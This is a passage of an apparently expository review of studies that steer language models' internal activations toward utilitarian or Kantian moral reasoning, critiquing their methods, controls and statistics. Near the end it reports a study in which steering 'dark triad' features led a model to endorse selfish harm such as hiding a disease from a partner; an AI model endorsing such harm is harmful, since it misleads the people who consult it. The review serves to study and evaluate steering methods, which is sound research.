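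This is expected if the edit shifts the log-odds of the two names by a similar amount on every dilemma. For example, if the unsteered logit differences range from −4 to 4, shifting them all by the same amount changes the mean share smoothly but leaves most individual shares close to 0 or 1. The edit equalizes the projections at each layer, but the shares still differ because the model's final choice also depends on everything outside the direction a.

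A user could reach a mean of 60% without access to the activations by prompting for utilitarianism on a random 60% of the dilemmas and for deontology on the rest. Because prompting hit both extremes precisely, the average error would be close to zero. This method might suit a social-science simulation in which 60% of the simulated people are utilitarians. Averaging each dilemma's distance from the target would show that the individual results are split between the two extremes.

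Each answer names one framework as its main one. If the utilitarian share were exactly 60% on every dilemma, repeated answers to Anna's question would appeal mainly to welfare about six times in ten and to duty the other four. The share measures how often the model picks each framework, not how it would weigh Tom's trust against his wasted evening within a single answer.

### Which parts of the method matter

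Several experiments removed or replaced one part of the method, and changing the source of the directions made a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues took activations from prompts that named a framework instead of from blocked models, and steered Llama-2 at every branch point, the average error rose to 38.7 points. The utilitarian share never fell below 49%, even when the target was pure deontology. Steering with directions from the same kind of prompt at the best single layer gave an error of only 9.7 points, so editing more layers made the results much worse.

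Steering more layers reduced the error when the directions came from blocked models. Steering only layer 17 gave an average error of 10.3 points. The paper reports this figure for the 100 dilemmas used to choose the layer, but the average over the full test table is the same to two decimals, so one set of results may be mislabelled. Editing the output of the feed-forward step instead of the whole stream gave an error of 15.9 points.

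Replacing Common Spatial Patterns with contrastive principal component analysis, which finds directions that vary more in one dataset than in another, raised the average error over the six targets tested from 1.8 points to 47, compared with 37 for the directions from prompts. Llama-2's utilitarian share stayed above 84% at every target. Partial least squares, which finds directions that covary with the framework labels, reached almost pure deontology at a target of 0% but still gave a share of 96% at a target of 40%. This is surprising because partial least squares, in its basic form, starts from the mean difference, which Common Spatial Patterns discards. The paper does not explain why a method based on variance did better, and it does not test the plain mean difference.

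The calibration step runs at every generated token, so it could also damage answers unrelated to ethics. Yuan and colleagues tested the steered models on school mathematics, trivia questions and translation between English and French. They found noticeable losses only in Vicuna and Yi, when the target was close to pure deontology. These were also among the settings in which the models most often broke the required answer format.

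GPT-4o rated the coherence of 500 steered answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.9 for Llama-2, 4.6 for Vicuna and 4.1 for Yi. Without ratings of unsteered answers, it is unclear how much of the difference between models steering caused. Steering increased the time per token by 15% in Vicuna, 39% in Yi and 52% in Llama-2.

### The same names choose the units and score the result

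The most serious objection to these results is that they are partly circular, because the first tokens of the two frameworks' names are used both to select the feed-forward units and to compute the score. A method that only made one name more likely and the other less likely would score as well as one that changed the model's moral reasoning.

The averages used to find u and d also include the tokens of a framework's name, because the blocked models' answers contain it. These tokens make up a fair part of a one-sentence reason. The edits then continue up to layer 31, at the end of the stack, where little or no computation remains between the edit and the logits.

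The circularity is only partial. The method chose units by their input vectors, which does not guarantee that blocking the deontological ones will lower the logit of "deontology". If it had chosen them by their output vectors, as Geva and colleagues did, blocking them would tend to lower that logit almost by construction. Steering only layer 17 also moved Llama-2's share between 17% and 93%, and many later layers still process the stream. But the edit could just as easily have affected the choice of a name in those layers as any reasoning about duties.

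Yuan and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the effect isn't limited to choices between the theories' names. In the first, Llama-2 chose between respecting rights and maximizing welfare, with neither theory named in the options. The share of welfare choices differed from the target by only 4.8 points on average.

The test did not rule out that the model simply preferred the letter B. It also used only one question, which the model answered 495 times at each target. Repeating the question makes the percentages precise for that question but gives no evidence about others. The question also asked which principle should take priority in general, and a model could endorse maximizing welfare in the abstract but still judge Anna's lie by whether it wrongs Tom.

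The second piece of evidence is the human check, in which annotators judged that the justification matched its label in 81% of sentences from Llama-2 and 85% from Vicuna. We would expect the same result if steering had changed only the framework's name, because the model writes the justification to follow the name. The annotators also saw the label before they judged the justification, which may have made them more willing to accept the label. Swapping the labels on some sentences would have shown how often they accept a wrong one. A better test would have been to ask them which theory was applied in unlabeled justifications from models that never had to name a framework.

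Xu and Sun scored answers in roughly that way. At its natural norm, their between-framework vector had only about a tenth of an instruction's effect on the gap between the two framework scores. They present this as evidence about the kind of direction that Yuan and colleagues extract, but the two are only loosely comparable. Xu and Sun's vector was a mean difference between prompts, added at one layer of newer models, while the calibrated method uses directions from blocked runs at up to 25 layers. Scoring the calibrated method's answers with such a rubric would test the objection directly. Those answers also contain verdicts, which the paper does not report.

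## Testing whether the vector carries the framework it is named after

A vector built from Kantian instructions may make a model reason more ethically in general without making it reason more like Kant. Xu and Sun tested for this by comparing each vector with one built the same way for the opposing theory.

### Why random vectors are too weak a control

Suppose a Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.3, while random vectors of the same length leave it unchanged. The vector's direction evidently matters. But if the vector came from comparing a Kantian instruction with a neutral one, the rise could have two causes:

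change in Kantian score = effect of requesting a theory + effect of choosing Kant's

A random vector contains neither the request nor the choice of theory, so subtracting its effect from the Kantian vector's effect leaves the influence of both. A vector built from the utilitarian instruction contains the same request. If that request affects the Kantian score equally under both vectors, subtracting the utilitarian vector's effect removes the request's influence and leaves only what depends on the choice of theory. In the two-number example above, this comparison reduces the Kantian vector's apparent effect from 4 to 2.

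*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Changing a single direction this way can produce the output a researcher expects, but through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for that feature.

Few steering studies check for side effects on related behaviour. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed twelve steering methods and benchmarks. Eight included a check of the model's fluency or its performance on general tests. Only two included a check of properties closely related to the target, and one of those checks was partial. Shi compared her direction with random vectors but not with a vector for a competing framing.

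Asking a model for Kantian reasons should normally make its answer less utilitarian. Xu and Sun therefore let the opposing score change, and test whether the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score more than the utilitarian vector does. Many other steering vectors should leave related behavior unchanged. For example, a vector that stops a model from refusing harmless questions should not change how it responds to harmful ones.

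### The competing-target test

The test needs two vectors, one for each framework, computed by the same method from the same situations. The model responds to new situations with the Kantian vector, with the utilitarian vector and with no vector, and a judge scores every response for both frameworks.

The judge was Qwen3.5-27B, a larger language model. For each framework, it gave an answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: using the framework's standard, applying it to the situation, and supporting the conclusion with it. The framework score Y is the total divided by six. Xu and Sun also tested the judge on answers they had deliberately altered. It gave no points for application when an answer only named a theory or reasoned about a different situation, and it gave an inverted Kantian argument no points for application or for supporting the conclusion.

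Selectivity measures whether an instruction or vector moves an answer toward one framework rather than toward both. If Δ_K and Δ_U are the changes in the two scores from the unsteered answer, the selectivity of a Kantian instruction or vector q is

Sel(q) = Δ_K(q) − Δ_U(q)

The unsteered answer about the cheating student scored 0.83 on both frameworks. The Kantian instruction raised the Kantian score to 1.00 and lowered the utilitarian score to 0.00, so the instruction's selectivity was 0.17 − (−0.83) = 1.00. Most of this came from removing utilitarian reasons, because the Kantian score had little room to rise.

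Specificity compares the two vectors on the same score:

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

The reported result is the average of Spec(K) and Spec(U), because one vector may contain a stronger request for a theory than the other. Suppose neither vector has any effect specific to its theory, but the Kantian one raises both scores by 0.3 and the utilitarian one raises both by 0.2. Then Spec(K) is 0.1 and Spec(U) is −0.1. Someone looking only at Spec(K) would infer a Kantian effect, but the average is correctly zero. The errors cancel fully only if the request raises both scores equally.

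Average specificity also equals the average selectivity of the two vectors toward their own frameworks, because the unsteered scores cancel:

Sel(v_K) + Sel(v_U) = [Y_K(v_K) − Y_U(v_K)] + [Y_U(v_U) − Y_K(v_U)] = Spec(K) + Spec(U)

Vectors and instructions can therefore be compared on the same scale. The instructions serve as a positive control. If asking the model directly for Kantian or utilitarian reasons failed to separate the scores, we could not conclude anything about steering from a low result for the vectors.

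A low result could also come from a noisy experiment, so Xu and Sun used an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to be useful. They set the margin at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point rubric. A vector pair counts as below the margin only if its one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is under 1/12 and a second test shows that the individual situations fall consistently below the margin. With eight situations there are 256 possible patterns of signs, so the second test's p-value cannot be smaller than 1/256.

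### Results from 32 situations

Xu and Sun ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each model, they computed 48 vectors, one for every combination of two frameworks, two collections of situations, two samples from each collection, two positions for the instruction and three recipes. They tried their settings on four development situations, fixed the analysis, then tested the vectors on eight new situations. Later they repeated the test on another 24 situations, using the mean-difference vectors at the higher of the two main doses.

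Instructions separated the frameworks clearly, with selectivity between 0.74 and 0.98 on the first eight situations, depending on the model and on whether the instruction defined the theory or only named it. The vectors barely separated them, and all six combinations of recipe and dose fell below the margin in every model. The table gives the results for all 32 situations together.

| Model | Selectivity of naming the theory in the prompt | Average specificity of the vectors | Upper bound |
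|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Even at the upper bound, the vectors in Llama had about 4% of the instruction's effect, but the doses were well below the vectors' natural norm. At the full natural norm, average specificity was still only 0.02 to 0.03. The confidence bound fell below the margin only in Llama, and the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect in OLMo and Qwen.

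Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge. At the higher of the two main doses, 5% of the matched pairs in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen gave word-for-word identical answers on the first eight situations. Any scoring rule based only on the situation and the answer must give such a pair a specificity of zero. In Llama and OLMo, these shared answers differed from the unsteered one, so the two vectors had changed the text in exactly the same way. In Qwen, about two thirds of them matched the unsteered answer. The identical pairs alone cannot establish the main result, because most pairs differed and could have differed in their moral reasoning.

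In the cheating-student case, for example, steering with either vector changed only the end of OLMo's explanation. Its answer was still to speak to the student and follow the school's policy. The explanation with the Kantian vector ended by mentioning the school's reputation for fairness and the students' rights, while the one with the utilitarian vector mentioned a fair resolution and due process. Reputation is a consequence and due process is closer to a duty, so these small changes hardly fit the vectors' names. Both answers scored 0.83 for each framework, the same as the answer without steering.

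### How much of the vectors is shared

The vectors' geometry helps to explain the result. Recall that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s is the shared component and d the specific one. If both vectors have length r and their cosine is c, then

‖v_K − v_U‖² = r² + r² − 2r²c = 2r²(1 − c)

The difference v_K − v_U is 2d, so the specific component makes up this fraction of each vector's length:

‖d‖ / r = √((1 − c) / 2)

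The average cosine between Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo. At a cosine of 0.90, the component of each vector along the direction that separates the two frameworks is √0.05, or about 0.22, of the vector's length. This component accounts for only about 5% of the vector's squared length, and the other 95% is common to both frameworks. In OLMo, the separating component accounts for about 8%. If the effect of a small edit is proportional to its size, a matched pair should have only about a quarter of the specificity that the separating direction would give at the same length.

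The part of the vectors that separates the two theories is small, but it isn't noise. Xu and Sun also compared each model's sixteen mean-difference vectors, which came from different collections, samples and instruction positions. The theory accounted for 4% to 6% of the vectors' squared length. When Xu and Sun randomly swapped the Kantian and utilitarian labels, the theory's share was almost always below about 0.2%. Still, the choice of situations and the position of the instruction accounted for four to seven times as much as the theory.

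To find out what the shared component represents, they recorded the model's activations under several other instructions, including one to apply an unspecified ethical framework. The shared component aligned more closely with this generic request than with the non-moral control paragraph. Vectors for virtue ethics and two forms of social contract theory also shared a large component with the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. At every layer, the shared component was at least six times as large as the framework component.

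The steering results supported the same conclusion. Adding the vector for the non-moral paragraph left both scores unchanged, so extra text alone does not explain the effect. Vectors from instructions that only named a theory changed the answers in much the same way as vectors from instructions that also defined it. Xu and Sun conclude that the shared component is mainly a request to apply some framework. This component may not be specific to ethics, because it had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the component shared by instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective.

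The request isn't neutral between the theories either. When added alone, the shared component moved answers toward Kant by a seventh to a third of an instruction's selectivity. OLMo was the only model in which this shift was clearly larger than the drift toward Kant that random vectors also cause. Every target-versus-neutral vector contains this component, which makes the Kantian vectors seem better than they are and tends to make the utilitarian vectors push answers the wrong way.

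Removing the request may not isolate the choice between theories, because a vector that contrasts two frameworks can still encode approval of an act. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that moral steering changes a model's approval of an act and its emphasis on a framework at similar rates.

### Tone vectors that pass the test

Xu and Sun checked whether the test was too demanding for any steering vector to pass. They built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone in the same way and had both judges score the answers with a tone rubric. The cosine between the two tone vectors was between 0.2 and 0.5, so the part that separates them was 25% to 40% of their squared length. The table gives average specificity for both kinds of pair.

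| Model | Frameworks, natural norm | Frameworks, twice the norm | Tones, natural norm | Tones, twice the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

At twice the natural norm, the tone vectors passed the test in all three models, with 25% to 40% of the effect of a tone instruction. The two answers in every pair differed. The test can therefore detect effective steering, at least when the targets are as different as optimism and pessimism.

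The shared component may not be the only reason the framework vectors failed. A Kantian argument has to identify a principle and apply it to the case, while a cheerful tone can come from the choice of adjectives. A single added vector may therefore be better suited to producing a cheerful tone, however little the vectors share.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison with 20 other human values. These come from Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The researchers built a vector for each value by comparing answers that expressed it with neutral answers to the same questions. They then steered the model toward each value and tested it on the other 19, which gave 380 combinations.

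Mean-difference vectors raised the scores of compatible values relative to those of opposing ones. This seems to contradict Xu and Sun, but the analysis first subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average gain. This removes any effect common to all the vectors, so there could still be a large shared effect in addition to the smaller pattern that remains. The similarities between the vectors also matched the theory less well after instruction tuning. In Qwen3.5-9B, their rank correlation with the circle's predictions fell from 0.46 in the base model to 0.24 in the tuned version. All of Xu and Sun's models were instruction-tuned.

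### What the separating direction can do

The obvious remedy is to remove the shared component and steer only along the direction that separates the frameworks. At its natural norm, this direction had only a tenth of an instruction's effect, as reported above, which is no more than a random vector had at the norm of the full framework vectors. The comparison disadvantages the separating direction because the random vector was roughly twice as long. The two framework vectors have a cosine of 0.90, so the mean difference between them is only about 45% as long as either one.

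At four times the natural norm, the separating directions recovered 0.19 to 0.43 of an instruction's effect, compared with at most 0.13 for a random vector of similar length. The ordinary framework vectors are about as long at twice their norm, and those pairs recovered at most about a sixth of the effect. Removing the shared component therefore helps, but part of the improvement did not hold up under the second judge, Claude Opus 4.6. In Llama and OLMo, it scored the edits meant to make answers more Kantian at or below zero.

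The direction might have done poorly because an average over many situations does not fit a new one. Xu and Sun therefore also computed a separate direction for each test situation, taking the difference between the model's activations under the two instructions. Adding this difference at one layer worked no better than the averaged direction and did not reproduce the effect of the instructions.

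The patching experiment described earlier, which copied the final prompt token's state from an instructed run, gave a clearer indication of why the previous edits had failed. Before seeing any patched answers, Xu and Sun decided that if copying the state at every layer recovered at least half of the instruction's selectivity, they would conclude that the edits had failed because they changed only one layer. If it recovered at most a tenth, they would conclude that the edits had changed the wrong positions.

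It recovered at most two hundredths. When only the state at layer 20 was copied, the Kantian and utilitarian patches gave the same answer in 14 of 16 cases in Llama, 13 in OLMo and 9 in Qwen. Xu and Sun suggest prefix tuning to supply what the instruction's own tokens provide. This method trains a set of extra internal states that the model uses as if they came from earlier words.

### Exceptions in OLMo and Llama

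A few vector pairs did reach the margin. In OLMo, the pair built from instructions that only named a theory had a specificity of 0.12 at its natural norm, about a seventh of what prompting achieved. The pair built from full definitions reached 0.14 at twice its natural norm, but lost too much coherence or accuracy. In both pairs, the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score below its unsteered level, and the Kantian vector lowered it further.

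Some of the name-only pair's 0.12 may come from one vector being a stronger version of the other. Averaging cancels a difference in strength only when the shared request affects both scores equally, and in OLMo the request favours Kant.

The exception mentioned earlier was in Llama at layer 26, where specificity was 0.09 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.16). Only the Kantian vector had much effect, mainly by making answers less utilitarian. Specificity was 0.06 at layer 24 and zero at layer 28. The larger test, with 32 situations, used layer 20, so it doesn't show whether the layer 26 result would hold with more situations.

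### How far the result extends

The experiments used only English prompts and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main test covers small doses at one layer and uses 32 situations, which is few for a claim about moral reasoning in general. Larger models might represent the two theories more separately, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

The scores are a more serious weakness, especially the Kantian ones. The two judges' Kantian scores had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for their utilitarian scores. The second judge's Kantian scores were also 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average, and no human readers scored the answers. Both judges' scores led to the same classification in the main test, and both judges detected the large effect of the instructions. But a judge that cannot reliably tell a slightly more Kantian answer from a slightly less Kantian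 one could miss a small effect of steering.

Xu and Sun did not test vectors trained to produce a particular kind of answer. Training might find a vector that separates the frameworks, but success on the target framework would not be enough to show that it does. Abootorabi and colleagues found that trained vectors raised their target values about as well as mean-difference vectors did, but the trained vectors' effects on other values showed almost none of the predicted pattern. A trained Kantian vector would need the same comparison with its utilitarian counterpart.

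### Comparison with the calibrated method

The results seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, who brought a model's utilitarian token share close to a chosen target, but the two studies differ in almost every part of the experiment.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Xu and Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3.5-9B |
| Source of the directions | Same prompt, with different pathways blocked | Different instructions |
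| Layers edited | Up to 25 in Llama-2 | One in the main test |
| Type of edit | Sets the stream's position between two directions | Adds a fixed vector |
| Prompt during steering | Asks for one of the two theories by name | Asks for a decision and reasons |
| Measure | Probability of naming each theory | How far the answer applies each theory |

The two studies' findings are compatible, because one method can control which theory a model names even if a vector from another method cannot control how the model argues. Both studies found that a plain instruction works very well when the user wants only one theory, and that directions taken from prompts perform poorly.

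The effect of editing more layers is harder to compare. Editing more layers improved the calibrated method in Llama-2, whereas Xu and Sun found that adding vectors at three layers worked like adding a stronger vector at one. But their three-layer test used target-versus-neutral vectors, which consist mostly of the shared request, so it gives little evidence about what the separating direction would do at 25 layers.

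The two studies conflict on what the steering controls. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method steers moral reasoning itself, while Xu and Sun treat their own weak between-framework vector as a test of the directions Yuan's method extracts. The experiments differ too much for either study's measurements to settle the question.

The prompts may account for much of the gap. The calibrated method's prompt already requires the model to choose between deontology and utilitarianism, so steering only has to influence that choice. The neutral prompt used with the separating direction doesn't ask for a theory, so steering creates the state that no prompt had produced in the two-number example. Xu and Sun used the generic request to apply a theory only to record activations. Adding the separating direction to a prompt that contains this request would show whether it can determine which theory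 the model applies when the model has to apply one.

The name itself may also shape the rest of the answer, because the model can use it when generating later tokens, just as it uses the words of an instruction. If steering in effect makes the model write its own short instruction, the calibrated answers could score well on Xu and Sun's rubric even though the edit directly changed only the choice of name. Scoring answers from the same steered models with and without the required opening would separate the two possibilities.

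## Whether steering changes the verdict

A user who asks a steered model about Anna's lie will probably want to know whether she may tell it. The results so far don't show whether steering changes that advice. Yuan and colleagues have the model give its verdict before it names a framework, and their calibrated edit acts on every token the model generates, so it could change the verdict as well as the framework named. They report the utilitarian token share at each of eleven targets but not how often the model answered "Morally Acceptable". Each model produced up to 5,445 answers (495 dilemmas at eleven targets), and most contain a verdict, so counting the verdicts should be easy.

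In their rubric, Xu and Sun deliberately give points for applying a theory to the case but not for reaching the verdict the theory implies. In the case of the cheating student, neither the Kantian instruction nor the vectors changed the model's choice.

### What a test of verdicts needs

Besides counting verdicts, a test needs cases on which the two frameworks disagree, because they agree about many acts, including Anna's convenient lie. A researcher can find such cases for a particular model by asking it for a verdict under each theory's instruction and keeping the cases where the answers differ.

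The test also needs both acts that only utilitarianism permits and acts that only deontology permits. Suppose Anna can stop Tom from finding and killing his sister only by lying. A researcher asks the model whether Anna may lie and, separately, whether she may refuse to lie. The table shows how each kind of steering should change the answers, using the strict reading of Kant.

| Question | Toward utilitarianism | Toward Kant | General push toward "acceptable" |
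|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable for Anna to lie? | More acceptable | Less acceptable | More acceptable |
| Is it acceptable for Anna to refuse to lie? | Less acceptable | More acceptable | More acceptable |

A researcher who asked only the first question could not tell whether the vector made the model more utilitarian or made it approve of everything. Another check is to subtract the vector as well as add it. If both make the model more permissive, the cause is probably the disturbance to the model rather than the vector's direction.

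The results should include the number of reversed verdicts as well as shifts in the logit difference, since even a large shift can leave the verdict unchanged. The logit difference here is the log probability of the accepting words minus that of the rejecting words. Reversals toward "acceptable" and away from it need separate counts, because ten of each would leave the acceptance rate unchanged.

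### Rule wording, outcome wording and the word "acceptable"

Shi comes closest to such a test. She took scenarios from ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives about social norms, and turned them into two kinds of questions. Rule-worded questions cite a norm and ask whether the action is acceptable. Consequence-worded questions typically begin "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". She divided the questions into four groups by wording and by the benchmarks' label, permissible or prohibited. Each group has 180 questions for training and 60 for the main test.

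In the main test, the correct answer is the same for both wordings. In one story, an accountant takes his company's money and hides the loss, which is wrong both under a rule against theft and by a count of the harm. The correct answer differs between the two wordings only in ten pairs of questions that Shi wrote by hand.

Shi trained one probe to tell rule wording from consequence wording and another to tell permissible from prohibited acts, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors. In Qwen, projections onto the wording vector had a correlation of 0.90 with the wording and 0.03 with the permissibility label. Projections onto the permissibility vector had a correlation of 0.86 with the label and 0.02 with the wording. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results, and in all three models the two projections were almost uncorrelated with each other. Shi concludes that the models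 represent wording and permissibility separately rather than as a single scale of strictness.

The probes separate the two properties, but the low correlation between their projections is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the four groups are the same size, a probe that tracks wording well and one that tracks the label well will have nearly uncorrelated projections, even if their vectors aren't perpendicular. The paper doesn't report the cosine between the vectors.

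Shi also tested whether it matters if the wording vector is added before or after the label vector. The order made less difference than it did for 92 of 100 random pairs of vectors. She reports a p-value below 0.0001, but a result at the 8th percentile corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08.

### What the steering shifts show

The table gives the average change in the logit difference when Shi steered Qwen with the wording vector. Positive numbers mean a shift toward "acceptable".

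| Wording | Label | Coefficient | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Permissible | +60 | +2.0 |
| Rule | Prohibited | +60 | +2.9 |
| Consequence | Permissible | −60 | −0.6 |
| Consequence | Prohibited | −60 | −1.4 |

Shi added the vector for rule-worded questions and subtracted it for consequence-worded ones, which may be why steering seems to have opposite effects on the two wordings. If the effect changes sign with the coefficient, adding the vector would have moved all four groups toward "acceptable". Shi says in her discussion that it did, and suggests that the model learned in training to associate rules with permission.

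Another of her results is also consistent with a general push toward "acceptable". Adding the vector raised the logit difference by an average of 2.2 over all questions about permissible acts. If that average weights both wordings equally, the increase was about 2.5 for consequence-worded questions, slightly more than for rule-worded ones.

Her comparison of layers supports the opposite conclusion, though its figures conflict with the main table, as noted earlier. Rule-worded questions moved away from "acceptable" on average and consequence-worded ones moved toward it, as we would expect from a vector that distinguishes the wordings. The paper is also unclear about the vector's direction. One passage describes a coefficient of +60 as steering toward consequence wording, while the discussion associates it with rules. Until someone resolves these contradictions, we cannot tell from the shifts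 which kind of reasoning the vector promotes.

The label vector, named after permissibility, should raise acceptance whatever the wording. But at a coefficient of +60, it raised the logit difference by 1.1 for rule-worded questions about permissible acts and lowered it by 0.4 for consequence-worded ones. In these results, it was more sensitive to wording than the vector named after wording.

Shi also rewrote 60 questions about permissible acts in terms of rules instead of consequences. The label vector and the wording vector each shifted the answers about as much as the rewriting did, so the size of the shift does not show that either vector reproduces the change in wording.

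Steering with the wording vector raised the accuracy of Qwen's verdicts on the main test from 61.3% to 65.0%, or from 147 to 156 correct answers out of 240. Eight of the nine extra correct answers came from consequence-worded questions about permissible acts, where the number correct rose from 11 to 19 out of 60. The unsteered model wrongly rejected most of these acts, so any push toward "acceptable" could have helped. More than nine verdicts may have changed, because new errors may have cancelled some of the corrections.

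### Three flips on ten hand-written questions

The hand-written pairs are a better test because the correct verdict changes with the wording. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine. A 70-year-old patient was first on the waiting list, but a 10-year-old child also needs it. The first question states that the first-come-first-served rule must be followed, and the second states that treating the child would save about 60 more life-years. Both ask whether the doctor may give the dose to the older patient. The correct answer is "acceptable" for the first question and "unacceptable" for the second.

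Before steering, Qwen answered four of the ten rule-worded questions correctly. Adding the wording vector flipped three answers, raising the number correct to seven. Qwen also answered eight of the ten consequence-worded questions correctly before steering. Steering flipped none of these ten answers, although their logit differences rose by an average of 2.6.

Shi argues that this rules out a general push toward "acceptable", because such a push should have flipped answers in both groups proportionally. But a general push flips only "unacceptable" answers that start close enough to the boundary. If steering adds 2.6 to every logit difference, a question that starts at −2 becomes "acceptable", one at −4 stays "unacceptable", and one at +1 was already "acceptable".

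If most of the pairs have the same labels as the medicine example, a general push toward acceptance would produce the results Shi found. The model's wrong answers to rule-worded questions would be rejections, and the push could correct those nearest the boundary. Its correct answers to consequence-worded questions would also be rejections, but the push might not flip them, because Shi says the model was highly confident in them and calls this a possible ceiling effect. Its two wrong answers to those questions would already be acceptances, which the push could only strengthen.

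The sample is also very small. If three flips fell at random among the 20 questions, all three would be in the rule-worded group about one time in ten. Shi acknowledges that the results are not statistically definitive and reports them only for the positive coefficient. The pairs come from a set of 32 hand-written questions, half of which concern law instead of morality.

A fairer test would include equal numbers of pairs where the rule permits the act and pairs where the rule forbids it. A vector that generally pushed the model toward "acceptable" would correct errors in the first kind and create errors in the second. A vector that made the model give more weight to rules would help with rule-worded questions of both kinds.

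### Whether the model uses the wording vector on its own

A vector for rule-based reasoning should detect that kind of reasoning even in unfamiliar phrasing. The wording probe was right on 19 of the 32 hand-written questions (59.4%), and guessing would do at least as well about one time in five. A simple detector that searched for hand-picked keywords got 75%.

On the main test, whose questions follow the training templates, the probe was always right, but so were two classifiers that only counted words or word pairs. Both classifiers fell to chance on the hand-written questions. Shi takes the probe's higher accuracy on those questions as a sign that it learned more than the words in the templates, though she grants that it is not the best way to detect the wording.

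The probe did better when she trained it on three of the four groups of source material and tested it on the fourth. Its accuracy was at least 90% on three of the groups when they were held out, but only 52% on the deontology items from ETHICS, where both kinds of question begin the same way. Her sources also contain different proportions of the two wordings, so the probe may have partly learned to recognize the source.

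Shi then removed both vectors' directions from Qwen's activations at layer 10, which had almost no selective effect on its judgments. So although adding the vectors can change an answer, the model can reach its usual verdicts without these directions at this layer. Shi's interpretation is that the model may represent the same information elsewhere.

She also gave the model neutral prompts and checked whether its position along the wording vector predicted the kind of reasons it gave. The correlation was −0.06 (p = 0.79), which implies a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the true correlation could plausibly be between −0.4 and 0.35. The test does not support the idea that the vector controls how the model reasons by default, but it is too small to rule out a moderate connection.

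### Flips that leave the verdict in place

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, steered permissibility judgments more directly. They gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and compared the probabilities of permissive continuations, such as "acceptable", with those of restrictive ones, such as "wrong". For each sentence, they built a vector from the difference between the model's activations on that sentence and on a close variant, such as "Lying to save face is morally". They added the vectors to the feed-forward outputs of ten layers, only at the last token.

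Liga and Yu chose the sign of each vector with a small trial dose, so that a positive coefficient would favour permissive continuations. This builds part of the result into the procedure. They counted a shift as a success if it went in the expected direction and exceeded 0.078 logits. They set this threshold by measuring how far the same method moved the balance between the same continuations after neutral sentences about subjects such as the weather. A shift of 0.078 would turn a 50–50 split into about 52–48.

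Steering succeeded on 20.1% of 284 sentences at the largest coefficient, 1.2, and on about 1% or less at the three negative coefficients. Liga and Yu chose the best coefficient on the same sentences they used to report the result, and they acknowledge that this may inflate the success rate.

Before steering, the model favoured a permissive continuation for 253 of the 284 sentences. The paper reports that steering raised this number to 278, a net change of 25 verdicts, or 9% of the sentences. But it also gives 278 as the number of sentences whose balance moved toward permission, whether or not the verdict changed, so the number of verdicts that changed is uncertain.

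In a second experiment, Liga and Yu changed only the five or ten units in the late layers that differed most between the two sentences. They report that all 284 sentences "flipped" with a positive coefficient and reversed with a negative one. But 253 verdicts were already permissive, and a positive coefficient couldn't make them so, so "flipped" must mean shifted past a threshold. The threshold was 0.039 logits, enough to move an even split by one percentage point. The experiment shows that changing a few units can reliably shift the balance slightly in either direction, but it gives little evidence of how many verdicts changed.

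Neither experiment tested whether the model became more Kantian or more utilitarian. A utilitarian vector should make the model more willing to approve of lying to save lives, but so would any vector that made permissive words more likely. Liga and Yu did not compare their vectors with random ones, and they list that comparison as future work.

*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) gives clearer examples of reversed verdicts. The researchers strengthened a model's internal features linked to the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. The steered model went from rejecting to endorsing harm in three dilemmas, in which a family profits from the exploitation of a child, someone smothers a baby to avoid capture, and someone hides a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. It continued to reject the harm at every setting in five trolley-style dilemmas, which trade harm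 to some people against benefits to others.

The paper attributes the difference to self-interest, since the harmful act benefits the person who does it in all three reversed cases. Steering can reverse a moral verdict, but here it did so by making the model more accepting of selfish harm. It did not change the verdict in the cases philosophers most often use to separate deontology from utilitarianism.

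### Steering a choice between two actions

A test can avoid the word "acceptable" by having the model choose what to do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* uses MoralChoice dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then add one of three kinds of context: the benefits of breaking the rule, a vivid description of the suffering it would relieve, or a close relationship, such as the hostages being the decision-maker's family.

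In most of the 22 models tested, the added context made the rule-breaking action more likely, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on the models. People in a small survey responded most to relationships and least to benefits.

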